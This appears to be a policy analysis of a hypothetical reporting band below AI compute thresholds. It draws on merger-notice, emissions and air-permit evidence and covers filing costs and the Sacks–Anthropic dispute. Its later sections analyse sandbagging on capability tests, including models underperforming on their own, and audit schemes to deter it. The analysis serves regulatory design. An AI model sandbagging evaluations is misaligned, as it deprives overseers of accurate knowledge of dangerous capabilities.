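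In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared deals that became exempt with deals that were large enough to need a notice throughout, to account for general rises and falls in merger activity. He also compared mergers within an industry with mergers across industries. Antitrust agencies are most likely to challenge mergers between competitors, so if notices had been deterring mergers, those mergers should have increased once they became exempt. The yearly averages come from the study's online appendix (Wollmann, 2018).

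| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of deals that became exempt | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of those deals | 160 | 12 |
| Notices of larger deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |

The agencies could still have investigated the exempt deals, some of which were reported in the press, but they almost stopped doing so. Among the newly exempt deals, there were about 324 more mergers a year between companies in the same industry than the comparisons would predict, or 235 more when Wollmann left out deals above $150 million. He concludes that nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. The notices had mainly worked by discouraging mergers that the agencies would otherwise have had to challenge.

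Public information did not make up for the missing reports. A later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023), found that after 2001 companies became much more likely to keep a deal's price private. By 2011 the number of deals with no published price had grown by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published price. Publishing an exempt deal's terms could only attract attention. AI developers below the threshold have a similar incentive to withhold information, and they also want to keep secrets from competitors.

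Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that investigations fell and mergers rose but denied that this showed any harm. The industry categories in Wollmann's study are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so many of the "competitors" may not have been rivals at all. The agencies blocked very few mergers either before or after the change. Wollmann had cautioned that the study did not weigh the costs of the extra mergers against the benefits of the exemption. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* also finds a shift towards mergers within the same industry, but one that differs sharply between manufacturing and services.

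Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* has since measured the harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. Clinics serve small local areas, so a merger of two can create a monopoly and still fall far below the notification threshold. The paper covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of which companies had to report. Where a reported acquisition would have left a local market highly concentrated, the government made the buyer give up clinics in almost 90% of cases. For similar exempt acquisitions, the rate was close to zero. After exempt acquisitions that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%.

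Wollmann estimates that a duty to report every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. The estimate excludes the companies' costs, which he suggests keeping low with a simpler form for small deals. That would amount to a reporting band below the existing threshold for reporting mergers.

### Tens of reports instead of millions

Scale partly explains the difference between the cash reports and the merger notices. An agency can read 1,732 merger notices a year, but not 20 million cash reports. An AI band would probably produce tens of reports a year, so a regulator could read them all. The notices for exported computers in 1998 were also few enough for officials to decide on each one within days.

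But the agencies that received merger notices had to decide, before the deal closed, whether to let it go ahead or investigate, and they could ask a court to stop it. In the hypothetical band, Developer A can start training without waiting for a reply, and an American state has almost no power over a model that stays below 10^26 FLOP. Officials who found something alarming in A's test summary could ask questions, warn the federal government or recommend a lower threshold, but they could not require safeguards. The merger evidence therefore probably overstates what a band would achieve in California, New York or Illinois.

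A band would be more useful in the EU, because the Commission can designate models below its threshold. A report from a provider at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could lead directly to a designation, which would impose the full duties, or to a decision that none was necessary.

| System | Reports a year | Decision after a report | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | 20.5 million | None unless an investigator searches for the name | Agencies opened about 5% over ten years |
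| Merger notices for smaller deals, before 2001 | 1,732 | Clear or investigate before the deal closes | About 8% led to an investigation |
| Hypothetical AI band in a US state | About 20 | Prepare, ask questions or review the line | None yet |

Regulators need qualified staff to read even 20 reports. The EU's evaluation unit for AI models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). One specialist could spend a week on each of 20 test summaries and finish in less than half a year. Checking whether the summaries were true would take far longer. METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. Examining 20 developers that closely would take about 12 people a full year. That is a third of the European unit, which already has to deal with every model above 10^25 FLOP. A state office with a handful of staff could perhaps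 do two or three such studies a year, and it would have to choose them carefully, relying mainly on the short reports. Audits that follow a report also affect how honestly developers test.

Confidentiality makes developers more willing to give real figures, but it can also hide that nobody uses them. The merger agencies strike a good compromise by keeping individual notices confidential, even from freedom-of-information requests, while publishing yearly counts grouped by deal size. Wollmann used these counts to show how far notices and investigations had fallen. Likewise, GAO could measure the use of cash reports because FinCEN logged every time an agency opened one through its portal.

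An AI office could keep a similar log of what it did after each notice, which auditors could check after a few years. Publishing counts would be harder with only 20 notices, because if just one company fell between 8 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, rivals could guess which one it was. The office could publish a year late and combine any group with fewer than three developers. It should also limit who can see the notices. More than 300 law enforcement agencies can search the cash reports directly, and a developer would be unlikely to trust a state with the details of an unreleased model if access were that broad.

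### What the EU and California have learned so far

Existing filings under the AI laws come from developers above the thresholds, and little about the filings is public. Neither the Commission nor California appears to have published how many it has received.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, and it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These are basic questions, which suggests that the companies' earlier reports had not answered them or that the Commission wanted more detail. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the heaviest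 duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. A reporting band would add more declarations of this kind, so the EU would have more need to check them.

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. They say the state must sort incoming information about incidents by urgency and make sure it receives enough about the serious ones. Both tasks affect how useful reports are. From 1 January 2027, the state office that receives incident reports must publish an anonymised summary every year.

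That summary may omit some of the year's most important events, such as the Hugging Face incident that McCandlish said the 10^26 threshold had missed. The Commission could demand answers about the year's incidents, but California has to rely on voluntary reports about models below its threshold. It is not publicly known whether California received a report about the Hugging Face incident.

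## What a band costs and who pays

A reporting band would impose four burdens. Developers inside it would spend staff time on the notice and the test summary. Developers near the floor would have to count their compute carefully enough to show that they are below it, even if they file nothing. Every developer that files would run some risk that its plans will leak, and the state would have to pay people to read the reports. The political argument in Washington is mostly about paperwork, which is probably not the largest of the four burdens.

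### Filing, counting, secrecy and reading

A hypothetical budget shows the rough proportions. Suppose 20 developers a year file under the design described earlier, and another 30 come close enough to the floor that they need to check whether they must file.

| Cost | Who pays | Assumption | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 20 developers in the band | 100 hours each at $150 an hour | $300,000 |
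| Counting compute | 30 developers below the floor | 20 hours each at $150 an hour | $90,000 |
| Leaks | 20 developers in the band | 1 in 200 chance of losing $20 million | $2 million |
| Reading | The state | One week of a specialist's time per filing, at $5,000 | $100,000 |

The total is about $2.5 million, or $125,000 per filing, and four-fifths of it comes from the risk of leaks. The hypothetical office that used notices to decide whom to prepare for gained $250,000 per notice, so on these figures the band is worth having unless the chance of a leak rises above about one in 90. The figures are invented, and a developer with nothing unusual to hide would lose far less than $20 million from a leak. But they suggest that a legislator who wants a cheap band should focus more on limiting who can see the notices than on shortening the form.

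Secrecy matters because developers treat compute totals and training results as valuable. When Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss, he remarked that labs rarely share such data. Manufacturers had the same worry when the EPA asked for the figures behind their greenhouse gas totals, since some would reveal how much they produced and how efficiently. The agency postponed collecting the figures and later built an online tool for the sensitive ones. Companies enter those figures, and the tool calculates the emissions and checks for errors. The EPA sees the results of the checks but does not keep the figures.

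An AI office could copy this by having Developer A enter its number of chips, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips achieved. The office would keep the total and any warnings, but not the details that would interest a competitor most. That would leave the office less to examine if it later doubted the total, so the developer would have to keep its own records for an inspector, as factories do.

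The cost of counting is easy to overlook because it falls on developers that don't have to report. The federal greenhouse gas rules reduce this cost for small plants. A plant that falls under the rules only because it burns fuel does not have to calculate its emissions if its boilers and other burners have a combined capacity below 30 million British thermal units an hour, which is too small to reach the reporting threshold.

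A similar test for AI could use the number of chips and the length of the run. In 60 days, 5,000 chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer with a smaller cluster would know, without measuring anything, that a run of that length was below 3 × 10^25. The test would have to use the fastest number format the chip supports, which can double its speed and so halve the permitted number of chips. It would also have to include any time the chips spent on fine-tuning or generating training data.

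### Emissions reports below the cap

California has something very close to a reporting band for greenhouse gases. Most industrial plants must report to the California Air Resources Board once they emit 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. From 25,000 tonnes, they must also hire an accredited outside verifier and surrender emission allowances under the state's cap. Plants between the two thresholds can file a shorter report. The upper threshold is 2.5 times the lower one, slightly less than the ratio of 3.3 in the hypothetical AI band. Cement plants and oil refineries, which are among the heaviest emitters, must report however much they emit.

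The design exempts plants in the band from the expensive duties, such as hiring an outside verifier. Verification has to be paid for every year, and a plant that emits 12,000 tonnes would pay nearly as much for it as a plant that emits 40,000. The equivalent in AI law would be to require independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, only above the regulatory threshold.

The federal programme has no such band. It generally starts at 25,000 tonnes and requires only reports. When the EPA created it in 2009, it estimated that the programme would cost companies $115 million in the first year and $72 million a year after that. It expected about 10,000 facilities to report, so the average cost per facility was about $11,500 in the first year and $7,200 a year after that. The EPA also considered starting at 10,000 tonnes, but kept the higher threshold because the lower one would have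 brought in thousands more facilities while adding only about one percentage point to the share of national emissions covered.

That reasoning only partly applies to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever plant emits it, so the EPA could ignore small emitters and lose little. The danger from AI models can't be totalled this way. A single model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP that gave real help with a biological weapon would matter more than 20 harmless ones above 10^26, and a regulator that measured its coverage by share of total compute would miss that model.

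Plants can also leave the federal programme. A plant may stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, or three below 15,000, once it has told the EPA why its emissions fell. The waiting period prevents plants from dropping in and out of the data and removes the incentive to cut output briefly to avoid a report. A compute band would need no such rule, because the duty attaches to a training run and ends with it. But a similar rule would be useful for duties on large developers. A company that crossed a spending threshold could owe reports until it had stayed below the threshold for, say, three years.

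In September 2025 the EPA proposed to abolish the reporting duty for 46 of the programme's 47 source categories and to suspend it until 2034 for the other, oil and gas. The agency said this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion and that the reports did not improve human health or the environment. California's rule rests on state law and does not depend on the federal one. The proposal suggests that a reporting duty whose main product is information is vulnerable when officials cannot point to decisions that the reports changed, because the only figure in the debate is then the cost of filing.

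The reports changed how some companies behaved, though not always as intended. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. The reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. But companies that owned both kinds of plant moved some emissions to the plants that did not report, even though the reporting duty came with no limit or charge on emissions.

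However, the EPA publishes each plant's emissions, so investors and neighbours can read them. Developer A's notice would be confidential, so A would have less reason to move work to where it need not be reported. A company with several training runs could still arrange them so that each stayed below 3 × 10^25.

The burden of a threshold also depends on how much money a company has. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) studied companies with plants inside and outside California. After the state introduced its cap on emissions, companies that were short of money shifted production and emissions to their plants in other states, while richer companies did not. Complying with a cap costs far more than filing a report, so this evidence applies mainly to the full duties above a threshold. It suggests that financially weaker companies would be the ones to rearrange their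 work in response to those duties.

### Inspections at 80% of the line

American air pollution law also has a band just below one of its thresholds, and the regulator bears most of its cost. A plant is a "major source" if it could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant in a year, usually 100 tons but less for toxic substances and in places with bad air. Major sources need a costly operating permit. Many plants that could exceed the threshold at full output avoid needing one by accepting a binding limit on their emissions, which they might meet by running fewer hours. Regulators call these plants synthetic minor sources.

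These plants clearly show settling under a line, because each has formally agreed to stay below it. The law allows this, and the arrangement arguably serves the law's purpose, since the plant pollutes less than it otherwise might. But someone has to check that the plant keeps to its limit. The EPA's monitoring policy recommends a full evaluation every two years for most major sources, and every five years for synthetic minor sources at or above 80% of the threshold. State agencies carry out most of these inspections and have more freedom to decide when to visit smaller sources.

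Suppose a plant could emit 150 tons and accepts a limit of 90. It avoids the major-source permit and can expect an inspection every five years. With a limit of 79, it would fall outside the 80% band and face fewer inspections, but it would have to give up another 11 tons' worth of production. The regulator spends its time on the plants whose limits are closest to the threshold.

An AI version would start at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would cover Developer A's run of 9 × 10^25 but not Developer C's of 6 × 10^25. A would not have to write anything. The state would occasionally check A's compute records to confirm that the run had stayed below 10^26. This would suit a state that mainly wants to catch miscounting. It would give little warning of new dangers, and the state would still need a way to find out which developers were above 80% of the threshold. The EPA's inspectors know this about plants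 because the plants' permits state their limits.

A legislature could also borrow that idea by letting a developer accept a binding cap on a run's total compute, including later training, in return for written confirmation that it owed none of the duties above the threshold. This would settle the kind of uncertainty that A faces when it considers more reinforcement learning. An inspector would have to be able to enforce the cap. In 2021 the EPA's inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to make sure that state permits for synthetic minor plants set enforceable limits.

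### Estimates for AI reporting

The best official estimate of the burden of AI reporting comes from the US Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024, which never took effect. It would have required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations or building a very large computing cluster to notify the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

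If all 15 companies had qualified, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time, which comes to $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A band with one short notice and one summary should take less time, so the budget above uses 100 hours. The official figure covers only the reporting. Companies would have had to pay separately for any safety tests they decided to run, and testing is much more expensive than describing the results.

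European estimates are less helpful because the Commission assessed the costs of the AI Act in 2021, before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. A study for that assessment estimated that a maker of high-risk AI products with no quality management system would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain it. A frontier developer's safety framework differs from a quality management system, but both are fixed costs that don't depend on how many products a company sells.

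Estimates for the American state laws are harder to find. Anthropic's federal framework would require more than those laws do. According to The Decoder, a covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot pick the most lenient.

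Suppose all this takes three full-time staff and an outside evaluation, which together cost $1 million a year, while a band filing costs $15,000.

| Company's yearly revenue | Band filing, share of revenue | Full duties, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

In both columns, the smaller company pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue. Fixed costs favour large firms in this way, and the ratio will remain unless the duties vary with company size. But the ratio matters less than the amount. Few companies would change their plans over 0.15% of revenue, but a cost of 10% could stop a start-up from training a model.

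Revenue is also a misleading guide to what a developer in the band can afford, because any developer training at that scale must have the money for the run. If the chips described above run at half their top speed and rent for $2 an hour each, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $34 million, and Developer C's run of 6 × 10^25 costs about $67 million. A $15,000 filing adds about 0.02% to C's training cost, and the full duties would add only 1.5%.

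The filing becomes a larger share of a run's cost as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, a run at the floor would cost less than $6 million after five years, and the same filing would be about 0.3% of that. The measurement evidence also implies that the floor should fall each year to keep pace with better algorithms. Both trends bring poorer developers into the band, so a schedule that keeps the band useful as a warning also slowly makes it more expensive for small companies.

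The state could recover its costs from the companies that file. Companies filing merger notices in the United States pay a fee that rises with the size of the deal, from tens of thousands of dollars to more than two million. With 20 AI filings a year, an average fee of $5,000 would cover a week of reading per filing. Charging Developer C nothing and Developer A twice the average would be simple, and it is one of the few ways to make a reporting duty burden a small company less than a large one.

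### How many developers would file

The total cost depends on how many models fall in the band. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

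Subtracting the low forecasts from each other, and then the high ones, gives roughly 58 to 158 models between 10^25 and 10^26. This estimate is crude because the two forecasts need not both come out low or both high. The hypothetical band covers slightly more than half of this compute range on a logarithmic scale, so it might contain 30 to 83 models by the end of 2028. If a quarter to a third of them arrived in 2028, a regulator covering all of them would receive about 8 to 28 sets of filings that year, from 4 to 14 companies if each filed for two models.

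An American state would receive fewer reports, because some of the developers are in China or Europe and might never be subject to its law. A floor at 10^25 would nearly double the number, not counting any extra models made possible by better algorithms or cheaper chips.

The forecast relies on outside estimates of compute, which were too high for many Claude models. If the same were true of every developer, some models now counted above 10^26 would belong in the band, and some now counted in the band would fall below its floor. Larger models are rarer than smaller ones, so the band would probably lose more models than it gained. If all the estimates were three times too high, and the models above 10^26 were spread evenly over a further factor of 100, the band would contain about 12 to 39 models by the end of 2028 instead of 30 to 83. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the estimates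 for other developers' models are as far off as those for Anthropic's.

Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A floor tied to the largest run would therefore give a small office a predictable workload and spare developers whose models had fallen far behind. But the floor would rise as the largest companies spent more, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so the office would get less early warning.

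### Sacks and Anthropic on the 10^25 line

The argument about small developers became prominent in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's draft federal bill proposed a line at 10^25. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused the company of promoting state laws that were "damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

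On 17 October 2026, under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But as written, he argued, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"; 24/7 Wall St. reproduces part of the post. On 30 November he replied to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay's proposals included independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reply: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise".

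Anthropic's published framework does not cover most of the companies Sacks describes. Its rules, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, apply "only to models trained using more than 10²⁵" operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Constantin notes that few developers meet both the compute test and the company-size test. The spending test would cover a start-up with a billion-dollar research budget and no sales, which answers a doubt raised earlier about Anthropic's proposal.

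The October draft may have been less careful than the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described it as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" that left some of them out (reply quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft kept the company-size test, a small start-up would have no obligations at first, however large its model.

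Sacks could eventually be right that the rules reach far beyond the frontier, because the line is fixed at 10^25 and a run of that size costs only about $11 million on the assumptions used here. Within a few years, many software companies could afford one. Those with more than $500 million in AI revenue would then legally be frontier developers, even if their models were years behind the best. These would be large companies, not start-ups. Updating the line regularly would prevent most of this spread.

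Sacks's claim about the current frontier is weaker. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore miss those models, even though it would be well below the frontier on Sacks's figures.

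The complaint about custom models depends on whether the law counts the original training compute towards each adaptation. Suppose a software company takes an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and adapts it for 40 clients, using 2 × 10^23 each time. If the original training counts, all 40 models fall in the hypothetical band and the company must submit 40 sets of filings, though each adaptation took little compute. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, here about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is far more than any of the adaptations used. VandeHei and Allen raise the opposing concern that people can customise downloadable models in ways that leave few safeguards. A compute count would not catch that, because removing safeguards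 takes very little compute.

Amodei responded in general terms to the charge of favouring rich laboratories in an August post archived by The Code, writing that Anthropic aims for rules that slow down the leading developers and help their smaller rivals. He cited California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain size. SB 53 does not completely exempt them, because it still requires transparency and incident reports from small companies with a model above 10^26. He was more cautious in a remark reported by Fortune (2026), saying that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

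Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a reporting band than to Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because the hypothetical band has no company-size test. Developer C, the start-up with a run of 6 × 10^25, would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework but would have to file under the band. The Institute for Law & AI recommends combining compute thresholds with carve-outs, exemptions and requirements that vary by tier. A legislature could follow that advice by exempting small developers like C entirely, but it would then not know which of them were approaching a dangerous capability, information that only a band would have provided.

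The state could instead ask C for the one-page notice without the test summary. The notice would take five hours of work and cost C about $750. The state would know that the run existed and whom to call, but not what the model could do unless C chose to tell it.

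## Whether a band encourages or deters sandbagging

Officials can check the facts in a notice about a training run against other records. A summary of safety tests is harder to rely on, because its value depends on how hard the developer tried to find out what the model can do. A weak test produces a low score even if the model is dangerous. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, and both developers and models can do it.

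### Why a score may be too low

A developer may deliberately test its model weakly to avoid the duties that a score above the threshold would bring. It might give the model one attempt at each task instead of ten, or withhold tools that a real attacker would have.

Other developers run weak tests because they lack time, staff or skill. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires specialists, and a start-up rushing to release a model may not employ any. Moving the threshold would change little for these developers, since they aren't trying to stay under it. Cheaper tests and clearer standards would help more.

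A model may also sandbag on its own, even when the developer is trying hard to measure its abilities. A fine on the developer does not directly affect the model, but it may affect how hard the developer looks for sandbagging.

An outside tester who gets a higher score than the developer reported knows that the original test fell short, but not whether the developer sandbagged or tested poorly. A fine large enough to deter sandbagging could therefore also hit a start-up that didn't know how to run the test.

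The incentive to sandbag also depends on what the threshold measures. No test result can move a model across a compute threshold, so in an American state Developer A would gain little by testing its 9 × 10^25 FLOP run weakly. At worst, a bad result could lead to awkward questions and perhaps a lower threshold later. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where the Commission could respond to a bad result by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP and imposing the full duties. It would be strongest under a law that set its threshold by test score.

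### When weak testing pays

The hypothetical law discussed earlier sets its line at 25 passes on a test of 50 hacking tasks and the floor of its band at 19. Suppose crossing the line costs a developer $10 million, and being caught testing weakly costs it $30 million in fines and lost business. Developer A's model would pass 26 tasks if A tested it properly.

| What A does | Chance that the state finds out | Expected cost |
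|---|---|---|
| Tests properly and crosses the line | | $10 million |
| Tests weakly, with no band | 5% | $1.5 million |
| Tests weakly and reports a score in the band | 40% | $12 million |
| Tests weakly and reports a score below the floor | 5% | $1.5 million |

Without a band, A saves $8.5 million on average by testing weakly. If a score in the band brings a 40% chance of an audit, A does better to test properly, and the same is true of any chance above one in three. A band therefore deters weak testing only if reports of scores near the threshold lead to audits. If officials don't act on the reports, the chance of an audit stays at 5% and A has no more reason to test properly than before.

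A small office could not audit everyone this often. If it can manage three thorough audits a year and 20 developers take the test, each faces a 15% chance of an audit and an expected loss of $4.5 million, so weak testing is still profitable. The band helps by letting the office concentrate its audits. If only six of the 20 report scores in the band and the office picks its three from those, each of the six faces a 50% chance of an audit and an expected loss of $15 million.

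The audits also have to detect weak testing reliably. At a 40% audit rate, if audits uncover weak testing only half the time, A's expected loss from cheating is $6 million, and A would cheat. To deter A, auditors would need to catch at least five in six of the cases of weak testing they audit.

The last row of the table shows the design's main weakness. If a score in the band is risky, A can aim below the floor, much as firms bunch below a second notch. A would have to hide eight of its model's 26 passes to get under the floor, but only two to get under the line.

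The larger shortfall is easier to notice. If A and an auditor both ran a 50-task test honestly, A's score would still be at least two passes lower over a third of the time, so an auditor who got 26 where A reported 24 would learn almost nothing. A gap of at least eight in the same direction would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. That is suspicious but not proof, so the auditor would also need A's records of how many attempts the model had and what tools it could use.

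Below the floor, A faces only a 5% chance of an official audit, so deterrence has to come from other people who might expose it, such as customers who test the released model or employees who know about the missing attempts. If they would expose A about 30% of the time, A's total risk of being caught rises to about one in three, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. That rate of exposure is plausible for a model that A sells to the public but much less so for one that it keeps for internal use.

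Running no test at all is simpler than sandbagging, and the compute band described earlier would allow it. Requiring one standard test would prevent this but cost more.

### Harrington's two groups

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where American firms seemed to obey the rules far more often than the rare inspections and small fines could explain. In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more often, with higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the less-inspected group moves to the other, and can return only after an inspection finds it complying.

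Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students, using these values in one version:

| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |

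A firm that thought only about the present would never comply, because complying costs more than the expected fine in both groups. But if inspectors find a closely watched firm complying, it has a 90% chance of moving to the group where a violation costs only 10 on average. With each period worth 90% of the one before, Cason and Gangadharan's formulas imply that this prospect is worth about 200 to the firm, so it would pay up to about 350 to comply. It therefore complies when doing so costs 200. If the chance of moving drops to 10%, the firm would pay only about 170, so it stops complying.

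The scheme also saves inspections. A firm that behaved as the model predicts would be in the closely watched group about 31% of the time, and inspectors would visit it in about 29% of periods. If the regulator spread the same visits evenly and always charged the higher fine, the expected fine would be about 88 and the firm would never comply.

The students behaved roughly as the model predicted, though the difference between the groups was smaller. The closely watched group complied 63% of the time, compared with a predicted 100%, and the other group complied 11% of the time, compared with a predicted zero.

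Evidence from real factories supports this. Under American air pollution rules, repeat offenders face closer scrutiny and higher fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage constant would require raising fines by 519%.

In the AI example, Harrington's scheme lowers the audit rate a regulator needs. Suppose a developer produces one model per period, faces a 5% chance of an audit in the lightly watched group, and returns there as soon as it passes an audit. By the same formulas, a chance of about 18% in the closely watched group would make proper testing worthwhile, instead of 33%. With 20 developers, about four would be in that group at any time, and the office would need fewer than two audits a year.

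Targeted inspection costs the regulator little, but developers would test properly only while closely watched, which means for about one model in five. Regulators may accept occasional violations by a factory because each adds a little pollution, but they could hardly accept weak tests on four models in five when one of those models might help someone make a biological weapon. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that targeting has no advantage over ordinary inspection if the regulator's goal is full compliance.

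Friesen also found a cheaper version of the scheme, in which the regulator moves firms into the closely watched group at random and inspects nobody outside it. For AI, this suggests that the office should add a few developers from below the floor to the audit list each year by lottery. The lottery would not catch many sandbaggers, but developers could no longer be sure that a low score would keep them from being audited.

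A reporting band also lacks part of what makes Harrington's scheme work. In that scheme, a factory can leave the more heavily inspected group by complying. A developer enters a reporting band because of its model, so complying won't get it out, and its next model will probably be more capable. A legislature would have to attach the reward to the developer, for example by offering lower fees or a quicker review after two clean audits.

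Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs. Both would certainly be true of AI developers. *Regulatory dealing* explains the same puzzle differently, suggesting that an agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. An AI office that deals with the same few companies every year could easily slip into such bargains, perhaps overlooking a late notice in return for a thorough test.

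### How far effort changes a score

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that testers can improve a trained model's performance in many ways, from careful prompts to outside tools, and that doing this well avoids underestimating the model. These methods can improve performance as much as training with many times the original compute, according to Heim and Koessler's estimates.

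The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a model's score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their methods. Anthropic allowed its model up to five attempts on some virology questions, OpenAI allowed 12 on some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. If a model has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, and testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the model would be expected to solve about 41% of tasks with five attempts and more than 99% with 50.

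| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 50 | Over 99% |

If the attempts are independent, a developer could truthfully report either 10% or 72% for the same model. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason. Even so, a score in a test summary is of little use without the number of attempts.

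More attempts are not always better. Google DeepMind tested AI research skills with either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, but long runs suit tasks that need sustained work, and short runs suit tasks where a lucky start matters. If a regulator fixed the number of attempts in law, that number would be wrong for some tests.

The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Nobody outside these companies could tell whether their testing was deliberately weak, weak from lack of effort, or thorough but unreported.

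### What the EU and California require

According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must elicit a model's capabilities using at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must also match what people who might misuse the model could achieve. A developer that expects well-funded hackers to use its model therefore can't rely on testing it with a single attempt and no tools.

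The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also makes evaluations easier to check later. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. Developers can show that their results are reproducible by, for example, giving the office their test data, code and elicitation techniques. An auditor with those could rerun the test to check the result.

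Like the rest of the Code's safety chapter, these duties apply only to models with systemic risk. "State of the art" is also a standard rather than a rule in Kaplow's sense, so developers won't know exactly what it requires until the AI Office has judged some cases.

California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, instead addresses the problem by forbidding frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

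The provisions on frameworks and transparency reports do not specify how hard a developer must try to draw out a model's abilities. A developer that deliberately ran a weak test and presented the score as the model's limit would probably be making a misleading statement. One that ran a weak test through inexperience could probably rely on good faith, at least if other developers of its size did the same. This distinction is sensible in principle, but the state would need internal messages or a whistleblower to prove that a weak test was deliberate.

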